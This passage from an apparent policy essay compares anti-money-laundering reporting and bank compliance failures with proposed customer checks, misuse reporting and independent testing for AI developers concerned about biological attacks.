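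If the 4% rate held for all 19 banks, investigators followed up on about 26,000 reports, or one for every 625 alerts. The banks spent roughly $94,000 for each report that was followed up, although the money also paid for identity checks and cash reports. The institute wants lighter rules, but its figures understate how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The tax authority's criminal investigators said in 2023 that the main suspect appeared in a report of some kind from a financial institution in 83% of the cases they had recommended for prosecution.

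Authorities recover very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seize less than 1% of the money criminals launder, and probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimates that authorities recover about 0.1% of criminal funds worldwide, and calculates that compliance costs more than a hundred times that amount. Both estimates depend on guesses about how much money criminals make. They also leave out crimes that people didn't commit because moving the proceeds was too difficult, and nobody can measure how many there were.

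Customer checks could still work for AI despite the low recovery rate. Recovering 0.1% of drug money barely affects the drug trade, whereas a single report that stopped a biological attack could justify the whole system. But attacks are so rare that almost every report would concern an innocent person, and officials might run the system for decades without learning whether it worked.

AI developers would file far fewer reports than financial institutions do. Anthropic's figures imply a rate of about 420 worrying research efforts a year. If five developers each reported that many, the authorities would receive 2,100 reports a year, about as many as FinCEN gets from financial institutions in four hours. A small team that understood virology could read them all.

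The number of reports would stay manageable only if the law gave developers no reason to send too many. Regulators punish banks for missing a suspicious transaction but seldom for filing a useless report, so banks file whenever they are in doubt. A developer penalized for every missed attacker would do the same, and might report every blocked biology request, however harmless it looked. It would be better to punish a company for having no working system than for misjudging a single user.

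Banks also avoid trouble by closing the accounts of customers who are expensive to check, such as charities working in war zones and small firms that send migrants' money home. AI developers might likewise turn away scientists from poorer countries or little-known institutions instead of paying to vet them. Regulators could watch for this by making developers publish how many applicants they refuse and where those applicants are from.

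Two other banking rules, both about sharing information, would suit AI well. FinCEN regularly sends banks the names of people under investigation for terrorism or money laundering, and the banks search their records for them. Banks may also share suspicions about a customer with one another without being sued. Under similar rules, the police could find out whether a suspect had been asking several models about pathogens, and AI developers could warn one another about users they had banned.

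### When the checker depends on the checked

TD Bank, a large Canadian bank, has a record similar to Boeing's. In October 2024 its American business pleaded guilty to breaking money laundering laws and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Its managers held down the compliance budget while the bank grew, and by the end its systems were not monitoring 92% of its transactions by volume. The compliance staff knew of serious gaps, but executives who wanted to save money controlled the compliance budget.

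In both companies, people responsible for checking the work relied on the business for their pay or resources, and warnings did not reach the government in time. The agencies that inspected their own laboratories had the same conflict of interest, even though they had no profit motive. In all these fields, the state sets the standard and can punish violations, while the organisations it supervises do most of the work of preventing failures. Several of the worst failures came when the people doing the checking depended on the organisation they were checking.

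The pattern doesn't explain every failure. A fully independent inspector might not have identified Ivins either, and banks recover little money partly because criminals hide it well. Dependence doesn't always lead to failure either. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer. But plane crashes are public, investigators usually find the cause, and regulators can ground every similar aircraft. A developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen might never learn of it, so an AI regulator would be much less likely to discover from accidents that its checkers had become too close to the companies.

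Independence also has a drawback, because outsiders know less about a product than the people who built it and need enough access to catch up. America's AI testers are not on developers' payrolls, but they still need developers' permission to examine closed models. This leaves them in a weaker position than the FAA was with Boeing, since the FAA could at least refuse to certify the aircraft.
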